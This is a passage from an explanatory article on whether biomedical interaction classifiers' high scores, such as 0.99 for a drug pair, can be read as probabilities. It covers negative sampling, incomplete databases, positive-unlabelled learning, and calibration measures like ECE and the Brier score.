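# Calibration of high-confidence predictions in biomedical classifiers

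## How a biomedical classifier comes to report 99 percent

Interaction prediction uses computer models to estimate which drugs, proteins, genes and diseases affect one another. A set of 1,900 drugs contains about 1.8 million possible pairs, far more than laboratories can test. Researchers therefore train a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes) and use its output to pick the pairs that merit an experiment or a warning. For each pair, the classifier gives a score between 0 and 1, which papers commonly call a probability. The score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies so that, for example, about 99 in 100 of the pairs it scores at 0.99 really interact.

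Suppose a model gives a score of 0.99 to a drug combination that no database lists. A pharmacist could easily take this to mean that there is a 99 percent chance that the two drugs interact.

A biomedical classifier can give a wrong prediction a score as extreme as a correct one. In *From Detection to Mechanism*, Dietrich (2026) trained three neural networks on drug pairs, leaving out every pair that contained aspirin. Two of the networks then scored aspirin with warfarin, a well-known interaction, at 0.983 and 0.986. All three scored aspirin with the antidepressant sertraline below 0.03, although those two drugs also interact.

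### Where the examples come from

Most of the work concerns four kinds of pair. *Predicting Biomedical Interactions with Higher-Order Graph Convolutional Networks* (KC, Li and colleagues, 2020) tests one network design on all four, and its datasets indicate the scale.

| Kind of pair | Members | Listed pairs | Share of all possible pairs | Origin of the listed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug–drug | 1,514 drugs | 48,514 | 4.2% | Drug labels and biomedical literature |
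| Drug–target | 5,018 drugs, 2,325 proteins | 15,139 | 0.13% | BioSNAP, a public collection of biomedical networks |
| Protein–protein | 5,604 proteins | 23,322 | 0.15% | Yeast two-hybrid screens, a laboratory test for contact between proteins |
| Gene–disease | 9,413 genes, 10,370 diseases | 81,746 | 0.08% | Genetic association studies, animal models and literature |

A pair listed in a database serves as a positive example. *A comprehensive review of deep learning-based approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction* (Xia, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) names DrugBank and TWOSIDES among the common sources for drug pairs. DrugBank draws on the scientific literature, regulators and drug companies. TWOSIDES lists drug combinations and side effects that are statistically associated in adverse-event reports from doctors, patients and companies.

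The share of pairs counted as positive depends heavily on the source. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 565,731 listed pairs among 1,900 drugs from a 2025 release of DrugBank. That is 31 percent of all the pairs those drugs can form, compared with 4 percent in the table above.

*ProtLink* (Zhang, 2026) takes its positive protein pairs from STRING, a database that grades the evidence for each association, and keeps only physical links with a confidence score of at least 700 out of 1,000. Drug-target data can be richer, because laboratories also publish measurements of compounds that barely work. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* (Friesacher, Engkvist and colleagues, 2025) takes measured potencies from the ChEMBL database and labels a compound active if its potency passes a cutoff. For the liver enzyme CYP3A4, the cutoff corresponds to blocking half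 of the enzyme's activity at about 3 micromoles per litre, and a quarter of the results passed. The inactive compounds in that dataset were therefore measured too, but most interaction databases include no measured negatives.

### From two molecules to one number

The first step turns each member of the pair into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Dietrich's networks represent a drug as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. They describe each atom with 31 numbers, then mix each atom's description with those of its neighbours in three rounds. The simplest of the three networks then averages over the atoms to get 64 numbers per drug. Zhang gets a protein's vector from ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, whose larger version produces 1,280 numbers.

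A model can also work without any chemical information. KC and colleagues gave theirs only each drug's place in the network of listed interactions, so a drug's vector reflects its partners, their partners, and so on. In such a model, A and B can score high because of their connections in the network, whatever their structures.

Next the model combines the two vectors. Dietrich's simplest network lays them end to end, 128 numbers in all, and passes them through further layers that finish in a single number, the logit, written z. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

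p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the logit for A and B is 4.6, then e^(−4.6) is about 0.010, and p is 1/1.010, or 0.99. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and −4.6 gives 0.01. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is 4.6. Adding 2.3 to the logit multiplies the odds by ten, so 6.9 gives 0.999 and 9.2 gives 0.9999. Doubling the logit from 4.6 to 9.2 therefore lowers the expected error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

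The sigmoid maps any input to a number between 0 and 1, so even a network with random weights would return values in that range. Any information the 0.99 for A and B carries about frequencies comes from training.

### Training on listed and unlisted pairs

Training adjusts the weights of the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the scores lie from the labels. KC and colleagues, Dietrich and Zhang all use cross-entropy. For a pair with score p and label y, where y is 1 for an interaction and 0 for none, the loss is

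−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

A score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 if A and B are labeled 1, and a loss of 4.6 if they are labeled 0. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 either way.

The formula needs pairs labeled 0 as well as pairs labeled 1, because with positives alone a network could bring its loss close to zero by scoring every pair near 1. But the tutorial *Machine learning for host-pathogen protein-protein interaction prediction* notes that its field has no experimentally verified non-interacting pairs to use as a standard, and much the same is true of drug pairs. Researchers therefore use negative sampling, in which they randomly draw pairs that the database does not list and label them 0.

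The usual ratio is one negative for each positive. Dietrich matched 38,337 listed pairs with 38,337 random ones and trained on four fifths of the total. Liang and colleagues, like Zhang, draw new negatives for every epoch (one pass through the training data) but keep the test negatives fixed. Over a full run, their networks therefore train on many more distinct unlisted pairs than listed ones, although the ratio within each epoch stays at one to one.

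Some researchers choose their negatives more carefully. Negatome, for example, is a database of protein pairs that are unlikely to interact physically. *LNMGAT*, a drug-target model, first scores the unlisted pairs with a simpler method and uses the lowest-scoring ones as negatives. Zhang tested one architecture on random negatives and then on a harder set, made up as far as possible of unlisted protein pairs that share a partner. Average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks positives above negatives, fell from 0.980 to 0.878. Much of the success on random negatives evidently came from pairs that were easy to reject.

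### Why the score could be a probability

Mathematics gives good reason to hope that a score trained in this way is a probability. Suppose 100 pairs have identical vectors and 70 of them interact. The network has to give all 100 the same score. The average loss is 1.39 at a score of 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.61 at 0.7, which is the lowest possible. More generally, if a share q of the pairs interact and the network gives them all a score of p, the average loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero only at the minimum, where p equals q.

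Statisticians call cross-entropy a proper loss. Of all possible predictors, one that outputs the true conditional probability, meaning the share of positives among cases with the same features, has the lowest expected cross-entropy. A predictor that reaches this minimum is calibrated, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

The same balance appears in the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, which is p − y, the score minus the label. At a score of 0.99, each interacting pair acts to raise the logit with a weight of 0.01, and each non-interacting pair acts to lower it with a weight of 0.99. These effects cancel when there are 99 interacting pairs for every non-interacting pair.

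So the 0.99 for A and B would be a real probability if training had reached this minimum, the labels were correct, and the training pairs were the kind people will apply the model to, but these conditions are hard to meet.

In Dietrich's test set, aspirin with paracetamol and aspirin with vitamin C are both labelled 0 because the benchmark does not list them, although both combinations have documented interactions. Random sampling adds more such pairs to the training data unnoticed. In *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*, a review of 60 studies, Reza, Kader and colleagues (2026) warn that models may then learn to separate known pairs from unknown ones rather than interacting pairs from non-interacting ones.

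The training sample must also resemble the population the classifier is used on. Cross-entropy is lowest when predictions match the share of positives in the training sample, which is half when there is one negative per positive. Zhang points out that a balanced test does not represent the much lower prevalence among all possible human protein pairs. Drugs A and B also may not resemble the drugs in the training data.

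Even with perfect labels from the right population, a model can be miscalibrated if it cannot represent the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give a simple example that no amount of data would fix. Half of the cases are negative and spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and the other half are positive and spread evenly between −1 and 3. Half of the cases in the overlap, from −1 to 1, are positive, so the true probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Logistic regression applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the features, so it cannot produce these jumps. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy rises smoothly and reaches about 0.8 at the upper edge of the overlap, where the true probability is still 0.5.

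Large neural networks tend to have the opposite problem. The mathematical result concerns the expected loss over the whole population, whereas training lowers the loss on a finite sample. A network with enough parameters to fit every training label can keep lowering that loss by pushing its logits further from zero, with no matching improvement on new pairs. Błasiok and colleagues use this overfitting to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets exactly, was poorly calibrated. They also note that many newer networks, trained on massive datasets, are fairly well calibrated.

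Related networks can give the same drug pair very different scores. KC and colleagues trained three networks on the same drug interactions and then scored tranylcypromine, an antidepressant, with melphalan, a cancer drug. They count this pair as a false positive after checking DrugBank. The network that uses only immediate neighbours gave 0.925, one that also uses second-order neighbours gave 0.478, and a third that includes still more distant neighbours gave 0.065. The expected loss has its minimum at a single value, so at most one of the three scores can minimize it.

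### Good ranking without good probabilities

Such failures may not show up in the metrics most papers use to judge a model. These mainly measure discrimination, or how well the scores rank positives above negatives. The most common is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting pair.

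A classifier might give three interacting pairs scores of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.40, and three non-interacting pairs scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. The interacting pair scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons between the two groups, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Halving every score keeps the order the same, so the AUC is still 0.89, but every predicted probability has changed. The average falls from 0.52, close to the proportion of pairs that interact (0.5), to 0.26. The highest score falls from 0.99 to 0.495, slightly below even odds.

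Changing a model's scores without changing their order doesn't affect its AUC. Dietrich's two networks that detected the warfarin interaction have AUCs of 0.888 and 0.899, but those numbers don't show how often a score of 0.986 is right. Calibration also doesn't measure how well a model ranks cases. A model that gives every case the average rate is perfectly calibrated, as Błasiok and colleagues note, but it is useless for choosing which pairs to test.

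Clinical models can also have similar AUCs but differ in calibration. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models that estimate a patient's risk of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Their AUCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84. The neural network was well calibrated, but a random forest overestimated the risk in parts of the range and a support vector machine underestimated it. Such comparisons are rare in interaction prediction. Most of the 60 studies that Reza and colleagues reviewed reported the AUC or similar measures, and only four mentioned uncertainty or calibration.

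## What event the probability refers to

Checking the 0.99 for drugs A and B requires counting how many similar pairs actually interact. The answer can change a great deal depending on the choice of pairs and the definition of "interact".

DrugBank alone yields three very different base rates. Liang and colleagues found the 31 percent among 1,900 drugs. *The curse and blessing of abundance* (Udrescu, Ardelean and Udrescu, 2023) counted 1,252,028 listed pairs among 4,417 drugs in the January 2022 release, or 13 percent of the possible pairs. *MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026) used the April 2026 release, which lists 1,456,772 pairs among 19,853 drugs, or 0.7 percent. Most of the difference comes from the choice of drugs. A model that scored every pair at 0.31 would be perfectly calibrated on the 1,900 drugs and about forty times too high on the 19,853.

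### Four events for one pair

Even with the population fixed, the 0.99 could describe any of four events.

| Event | Meaning for A and B | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | A particular database has an entry for the pair | Look it up |
| Pharmacological interaction | One drug changes the level or effect of the other in the body | Laboratory experiments or a trial in volunteers |
| Clinical significance | The change is large enough that a prescriber should act on it | Expert judgement of dose, severity and patient |
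| Harm | The interaction injures this patient | Follow the patient |

Every interaction that injures a patient is clinically significant, and every clinically significant interaction is pharmacological. Harm is therefore at most as probable as clinical significance, which is at most as probable as a pharmacological interaction. The probability that a database lists a pair has no fixed place in this order, because databases miss real interactions and also list pairs with no demonstrated effect. DrugBank's entry for ibuprofen lists interactions with 1,236 approved drugs. For one of them, the HIV drug abacavir, the entry states that ibuprofen "may decrease the excretion rate", which is a weaker claim than a measured effect.

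Some listed drug pairs are themselves predictions. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the British National Formulary (BNF), the French medicines agency's Thesaurus and the American Micromedex, which are all reference works for clinicians. BNF editors grade the evidence for an interaction as "theoretical" when they infer the interaction from test-tube studies or from related drugs.

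The networks described so far learn from listings, so with perfect training their scores would give the probability that a pair is listed. Whether a pair is listed depends on the reference work. The three works together contain 121,351 pairs, of which 78 percent appear in only one work and 5.7 percent in all three. This is partly because the works cover different drugs, but even among listed pairs of the 690 drugs found in all three, 56 percent appear in only one work. A model that reproduced the BNF exactly could give each BNF pair a score of 0.99, but only 28 percent of those pairs appear in Micromedex.

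Drug interaction databases disagree even about drugs that pharmacists watch carefully. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases on six blood thinners. Of 2,496 interactions, 13 percent appear in all three databases and 64 percent appear in only one.

An interaction is also much more likely to be listed than to be clinically significant. *A Clinical Pharmacy Service to Prevent Drug–Drug Interactions and Potentially Inappropriate Medication* reports 481 interactions among 97 older patients checked on admission to a German regional hospital. Of these, 118 (25 percent) counted as clinically relevant, and 76 of those were moderate. If A and B were a typical pair from that hospital, a 99 percent chance of being listed would mean roughly a 25 percent chance of being clinically relevant. The figure could easily differ for other patients, or for drugs that doctors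 rarely prescribe together.

Harm is even harder to treat as a property of a drug pair. *Factors Associated with the Practice of Assessing Drug–Drug Interactions Among Pharmacists* cites a meta-analysis in which 65 percent of hospital inpatients had a potential interaction and 17 percent had a clinically evident one. The figures are far lower under stricter definitions, which require specialists to judge that the interaction probably caused an injury. Kontsioti and colleagues note that the outcome depends on dose, age, other illnesses and inherited differences in drug-metabolising enzymes. A model that receives only the two molecules has to output the same probability, such as 0.99, for a healthy adult taking a single dose and a frail patient taking both drugs every day.

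### What a STRING score measures

Protein pairs raise the same problem. STRING, the database from which Zhang took positive examples, is a harder case because its makers do calibrate their scores. Its help pages describe the score as approximately the probability that an association between two proteins exists. It is therefore more reasonable to read a STRING score of 0.99 as a probability than the output of an untested network, but which event that probability refers to depends on what "association" means.

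*The STRING database in 2025* (Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues, 2024) defines a functional association as a contribution by two different proteins to a common function. The proteins need not touch, and may even work against each other within that function. STRING's makers calibrate the scores by measuring the raw strength of each kind of evidence, such as how often two proteins appear in the same papers, and converting it to a likelihood with a curve fitted to KEGG, a collection of pathway maps. According to *Computer aided analysis of disease linked protein networks*, two proteins on the same KEGG map count as a true association and two on different maps as a false one. A functional score of 0.99 therefore roughly means that 99 in 100 pairs with evidence that strong would share a map.

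STRING also offers a physical network, benchmarked against Complex Portal, a database of protein complexes. A link in this network means that two proteins bind directly or belong to the same complex, possibly with other proteins between them. A third network covers regulation and is benchmarked against known cases from the SIGNOR database. None of the scores measures how strongly two proteins bind. According to the help pages, an indirect association with plenty of evidence can score higher than a physical one with less.

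The highest scores also depend on how STRING combines evidence. It sorts the evidence into seven channels, including experiments, curated databases and text mining, and assumes a prior probability of 0.041 that two random proteins are associated. The calculation removes this prior from each channel's score, multiplies together the doubt that remains in each channel, and adds the prior back once. For a channel score of 0.8, the adjusted score is

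(0.8 − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041) = 0.79

which leaves a doubt of 0.21. Three such channels leave 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.009, and the combined score is 0.99.

That multiplication is valid only if the channels are independent, and STRING's developers say they largely are. But one publication could reach the text-mining channel through its abstract, the experiments channel through an interaction database and the curated channel through a pathway map. If all three scores of 0.8 came from the same publication, the combined score should be closer to 0.8 than to 0.99. The benchmark is not fully independent of the evidence either, because both it and the curated channel use KEGG.

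A classifier trained on STRING estimates the chance that a pair of proteins has a STRING score at or above the cutoff, which Zhang sets at 700 out of 1,000. If STRING's scores are calibrated, about 3 in 10 of the links scored at 700 are wrong, yet they get the same label as links scored at 999. The classifier could therefore predict the label correctly 99 times in 100 and still be wrong much more often about whether the proteins are linked.

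### Pairs that no database lists

An unlisted pair may still interact, because absence from a database shows only that nobody has recorded an interaction there. KC and colleagues define a label of 0 as the absence of experimental evidence for an interaction, but they call pairs with that label non-interactions when describing their loss function.

DrugBank's history suggests how many interactions a database can be missing. Udrescu and colleagues found 12,089 listed drug pairs in the January 2011 release, or 1.7 percent of the possible pairs among its 1,198 drugs. Eleven years later the share was 13 percent, and the average drug had gone from 20 listed partners to 567. New drugs account for part of the growth in entries, but the rise in the share suggests that a model trained on the 2011 release would have treated as negatives many pairs that DrugBank later listed. DrugBank has also removed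 entries, filtering out some interactions in the releases that followed large additions.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, drew 4,906 protein records from outside a specialised database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. A manual search found that 348 of these records, or 7 percent, belonged in the database.

Their paper also gives the standard formula for learning from listed and unlisted cases, a problem known as positive-unlabelled learning. Write x for the features of a pair. A real interaction gets into the database only if someone records it, so the chance of listing is the chance that the pair interacts multiplied by the chance that a real interaction with those features gets recorded. Elkan and Noto assume that the second chance is a constant, c, for all real interactions, and that the database contains no false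 entries. Then

P(listed given x) = c × P(interacts given x)

where c is the share of true interactions that the database lists.

Nobody knows c for drug interactions, but comparing reference works gives a rough guess. For the 690 drugs that the BNF, Micromedex and the Thesaurus all cover, the BNF lists 60 percent of the interactions in Micromedex and 71 percent of those in the Thesaurus. If Micromedex were a random sample of the real interactions, c for the BNF would be about 0.6.

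Suppose that c is 0.6 and that training includes every possible pair. A perfectly trained model should then give a pair that is certain to interact a score of only 0.6, because 40 percent of such pairs are missing from the list. A pair with a 50 percent chance of interacting should score 0.3. Elkan and Noto point out that no correct score can exceed c. A score of 0.99 for A and B would therefore mean that the model had overfitted, that its training sample did not represent all pairs, or that c was much higher than 0.6.

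The pharmacist also knows that A and B are unlisted, which is itself weak evidence against an interaction. For an unlisted pair with score g, Elkan and Noto derive

P(interacts given x and unlisted) = ((1 − c) / c) × (g / (1 − g))

With c at 0.6 and g at 0.3, this comes to 0.67 × 0.43, or 0.29. The 50 percent chance falls to 29 percent once someone has searched the database and found nothing.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the model's scores over listed cases held out of training. In a test on 500 artificial positives, a fifth of them labeled, and 1,000 negatives, they got 0.193; the true value was 0.2. The method needs features that leave almost no doubt about which cases are positive. If the features of the listed drug pairs implied an average 80 percent chance of interacting, the estimate would be 0.48 instead of 0.6. Dividing a score of 0.3 by 0.48 would then give a probability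 of 0.63 instead of the correct 0.5.

### Research attention

The formula assumes that every true interaction is equally likely to be listed. This assumption describes interaction databases poorly, although *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still calls it standard in the field.

Coverage varies by type of drug. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* compares DrugBank with a US government drug terminology. The two listed similar numbers of interactions, but only 2,801 were in both, while 8,751 were only in DrugBank and 6,591 only in the government terminology. The government terminology had many more interactions than DrugBank for protease inhibitors and far fewer for anticholinesterases, so c cannot be the same for both classes in both databases. Coverage also varies with severity. Kontsioti and colleagues found that interactions rated critical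 were more likely to appear in several reference works. Finally, coverage varies with the purpose of a source. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years* pools 15 collections, some devoted to HIV, hepatitis or cancer drugs. The collections hold 2,558,568 different pairs and overlap little.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for inferring drug interactions based on heterogeneous attributes* uses 548 drugs with 6,036 listed interactions, but 97 of the drugs have no listed interactions. A few of these may not interact with any other drug in the set, but a lack of research is at least as plausible an explanation.

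Documentation for protein databases acknowledges that high scores can partly reflect how much a protein has been studied. STRING's help pages warn that a higher score cutoff gives a network "more biased toward well-studied proteins and pathways". Open Targets' *Molecular interactions* explains that scores in IntAct, a database of physical interactions, rise with the number of reports of an interaction. It says a high score can come from strong evidence, but also from "a social bias on studying certain proteins". Neither source gives a figure for the size of the bias.

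Uneven listing can distort both a model's estimates of interaction and its ranking of drug pairs. Suppose two pairs each have a 50 percent chance of interacting. One consists of famous drugs, whose interactions have a 90 percent chance of being listed, and the other of obscure drugs, whose interactions have a 10 percent chance. A model that perfectly predicts listing scores the famous pair at 0.45 and the obscure pair at 0.05. Dividing both scores by an average c of 0.6 gives 0.75 and 0.08, when both should be 0.50. Elkan and Noto note that with a constant c, the scores would at least rank pairs in the right order. With uneven listing, an obscure pair that certainly interacts would score 0.10, well below the famous pair's 0.45.

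Models that use only the network of listed interactions, such as KC and colleagues', are especially vulnerable to differences in how much drugs have been studied. They rate a drug with many listed partners as likely to have more, whether those listings result from its chemistry or from decades of study. Ibuprofen's 1,236 partners probably reflect both, and the network alone cannot separate them. Searching the literature for a model's top-ranked pairs does not solve this problem, because a search can only confirm pairs that somebody has studied.

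Riyazat and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that models rely on familiarity with the drugs. They compared how well 32 systems predicted the mechanism behind listed drug interactions, such as whether one drug slows the breakdown of the other. Only their own system became more accurate on drugs that were rare in the training data. The test covers mechanisms rather than the chance of an interaction, so it cannot show how much research attention distorts a score of 0.99.

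### Choosing better negatives

Recent methods try to reduce the number of hidden interactions among the negatives. *ProDTI*, a drug-target method from October 2026, addresses the bias that random negatives cause, which is worst for new drugs and little-studied targets.

One remedy is to use as negatives only pairs that look unlikely to interact. *Enhancing drug-target interaction prediction with graph representation learning and knowledge-based regularization* gives each unlisted drug-target pair a reliability score that combines two dissimilarities. The first is 1 minus the chemical similarity between the drug and the closest drug known to hit the target. The second is 1 minus the sequence similarity between the target and the closest protein that the drug is known to hit. If these similarities are 0.2 and 0.1, the dissimilarities are 0.8 and 0.9, and equal weights give a reliability of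 0.85. If the chemical similarity is 0.9 instead, the chemical dissimilarity is only 0.1, and the pair is less likely to be used as a negative.

This should remove some false negatives, but the selection still depends on which partners researchers have already found. If a target has only one known drug, nearly every other drug looks dissimilar to that drug, so the method finds many "reliable" negatives for the proteins that researchers have studied least. *LNMGAT*, which takes the lowest-scoring unlisted pairs as its negatives, could have the same problem, because its first-stage scores also come from listed interactions. Choosing easy negatives also leaves the doubtful pairs out of training. The model may then separate listed interactions from the chosen negatives very well and still have no basis for deciding whether a doubtful pair's probability should be 0.3 or 0.8.

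Other methods keep all the unlisted pairs but change their weight relative to the positives. *Prediction of bacterial protein–compound interactions with only positive samples* criticises an earlier method that treats unlisted pairs as negatives and gives the positives extra weight, because the right weight is hard to find and the result is hard to evaluate without reliable negatives. The extra weight also raises the scores, so they no longer estimate even the probability that a pair is listed.

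The most direct way to correct for uneven listing is to replace the constant c with a propensity score, the chance that a particular true interaction gets listed. For the famous and obscure pairs above, dividing by the propensity would give the correct 50 percent in both cases (0.45/0.9 and 0.05/0.1). But the listed pairs alone do not show whether a drug has few entries because it rarely interacts or because few people have studied it. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that current approaches must either estimate these propensities or make overly restrictive assumptions about how listing works.

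The usual one-to-one sampling of listed and unlisted pairs pushes scores up, while incomplete listing pulls them down. The 548-drug dataset has about 24 unlisted pairs for every listed one, so balanced sampling multiplies the odds of listing by 24, an example of prior shift. With c at 0.6 and listing completely random, a perfectly trained model would give these scores:

| True chance of interacting | Chance of being listed | Score after balanced training |
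|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 97% | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The two errors cancel for pairs with a 97 percent chance of interacting, so someone who checked only those pairs would find the model well calibrated. But a pair with a 10 percent chance of interacting would score 0.61, and a pair certain to interact would score below 0.99.

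## Calibration and how to test it near 99 percent

The model in the last table was right about pairs with a 97 percent chance of interacting and badly wrong about pairs with a 10 percent chance. Calibration can hold at one score and fail at another, so its definition takes one score at a time. Write f(X) for the score that a model gives a pair with features X, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the pair interacts and 0 if it does not. The model is calibrated at p if

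P(Y = 1 given f(X) = p) = p

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses this definition and calls a model "calibrated" only if the equation holds for every p from 0 to 1. The claim about drugs A and B requires the equation to hold only at p = 0.99.

### From correct on average to correct for every pair

Researchers who predict patients' risks use weaker and stronger versions of this condition. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out four levels in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

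| Level | What has to match | What it establishes about a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score and the overall share of positives | Nothing about that score in particular |
| Weak | As above, and the scores have the right spread | High scores are not too extreme as a general trend |
| Moderate | Each score and the share of positives among cases with that score | 99 in 100 cases with that score are positive |
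| Strong | Each score and the share of positives for every combination of features | 99 in 100 cases with exactly these features are positive |

Mean calibration compares the sum of a model's predicted probabilities with the number of cases observed. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tests ADNEX on 894 women. ADNEX estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its probabilities added up to about 353, but 434 of the women had malignant tumours. The ratio of observed to expected cases was therefore 1.23, so the model underestimated the risk on average.

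To test weak calibration, researchers fit a logistic regression to new cases with the model's own logit z as the only feature:

logit of the observed frequency = a + b × z

The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high predicted risks too high and low ones too low. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means the scores are too high on average.

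Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed on patients from 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. A score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6. The intercept alone would reduce that to 3.56, or a probability of 0.97, and the slope alone would reduce it to 2.9, or 0.95.

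A model can be miscalibrated even when its calibration intercept and slope are perfect. *A calibration hierarchy* includes a simulation in which the true risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the model used the biomarker itself. The intercept and slope were perfect on the development data, as standard fitting methods guarantee, but a flexible curve of observed against predicted risk deviated from the diagonal. The pharmacist would find 99 interactions in 100 pairs only if the model had moderate calibration, as defined at the start of this section.

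The pharmacist would prefer strong calibration, because the question is about A and B, not all the pairs that share their score. Van Calster and colleagues call this level utopian. Strong calibration requires the right form of model, including every nonlinear effect and every interaction between features, and enough data to estimate all the coefficients without error. The features also have to be measured the same way everywhere.

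No one can check it in practice either. One simulated dataset had 100 patients and 81 combinations of four simple features. Many combinations therefore belonged to a single patient, so their observed frequency was 0 or 1. Nearly every pair of molecules has its own combination of features. The two molecules either interact or they do not, and that single result cannot confirm a predicted probability of 0.99.

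Checking calibration within subgroups can reveal some errors that an overall check misses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 drug pairs a score of 0.99. Of these, 900 join two well-studied drugs, and all 900 interact. The other 100 include an obscure drug, and 90 of them interact. In total, 990 of the 1,000 pairs interact, so the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.99, but 90 percent is a better estimate for a pair that includes an obscure drug. Counting those pairs separately would reveal this. Finer subgroups give more specific estimates but contain fewer cases, and the counts soon become too small to trust.

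### A calibrated model that is useless

Calibration alone does not make a model worth using. A model that scores every pair among DrugBank's 1,900 drugs at 0.31, the share of pairs that are listed, is calibrated in both the mean and the moderate sense, but its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. It has no calibration slope because all its logits are the same.

A calibrated model can give a pair a score of 0.99 only if its features identify a group of pairs in which 99 percent interact. A model with too little information to do this should give lower scores, so the absence of 0.99s in its output doesn't mean it is broken.

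### Too extreme or too high

Overconfidence and overestimation can produce the same error at 0.99. The two tables below describe hypothetical models that each score 5,000 pairs, 1,000 at each of five values.

An overconfident model:

| Score | Pairs that interact | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 250 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 750 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 909 | 91% |

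An overestimating model:

| Score | Pairs that interact | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 474 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 908 | 91% |

When either model gives a score of 0.99, it is right about 91 percent of the time. The overconfident model's average score is correct because its low scores are too low by as much as its high scores are too high. Its calibration slope is 0.5 and its intercept is 0. The overestimating model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.3, so the true odds are a tenth of the predicted odds at every score. The overestimating model predicts 2,500 interactions, and 1,485 occur.

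Checking only the pairs at 0.99 cannot distinguish these faults, which have different causes and need different corrections. Researchers also mix up the names. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, calls a model "severely overconfident" when its probabilities lie far above the observed frequencies because it has learned too high a prevalence, but this fault is overestimation in the terms used here.

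### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequencies in such a table against the scores. Real scores rarely take only five values, so researchers usually sort them into bins, and small changes to the bins can change the diagram drastically. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) determine the bins from the data. Their method sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the score rises. The resulting plot rises in steps, and anyone can reproduce it. The top step needs care because, if the highest-scoring pair interacts, that pair alone can form a step with an observed frequency of 100 percent.

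The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the gap between the average score and the observed frequency, and weight it by the bin's share of all predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. The bins usually have equal width, with the top bin covering 0.9 to 1, for example. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses the same formula but puts an equal number of predictions in each bin. Friesacher and colleagues consider it more robust, because the frequency in a bin is noisy when the bin holds only a few predictions.

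Errors in opposite directions can cancel in either kind of bin. Suppose 100 pairs score 0.91 and 99 of them interact, while another 100 score 0.99 and 91 interact. In a shared bin, the average score and the observed frequency are both 0.95, so the gap is zero.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)², and lower is better. It splits into three parts, which Murphy described in 1973 as reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) matches them to the newer names used here:

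Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between score and observed frequency. Discrimination measures how far the observed frequencies at different scores lie from the overall prevalence. Uncertainty is prevalence × (1 − prevalence), and depends only on the data. For the two imaginary models above, the rounded figures are:

| | Overconfident model | Overestimating model |
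|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.092 | 0.203 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.158 |
| Miscalibration | 0.012 | 0.073 |
| Discrimination | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.209 |

The overestimating model has a better Brier score despite six times the miscalibration, because it discriminates better and because fewer of its pairs interact, which makes them easier to predict. To allow for prevalence, researchers can divide the Brier score by that of a model that always predicts the prevalence, and subtract the result from 1. The overconfident model then scores higher, at 0.32 against 0.24. The model that scores every pair at 0.31 gets 0 on this scale, despite an ECE of 0.

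### A low ECE with a bad top score

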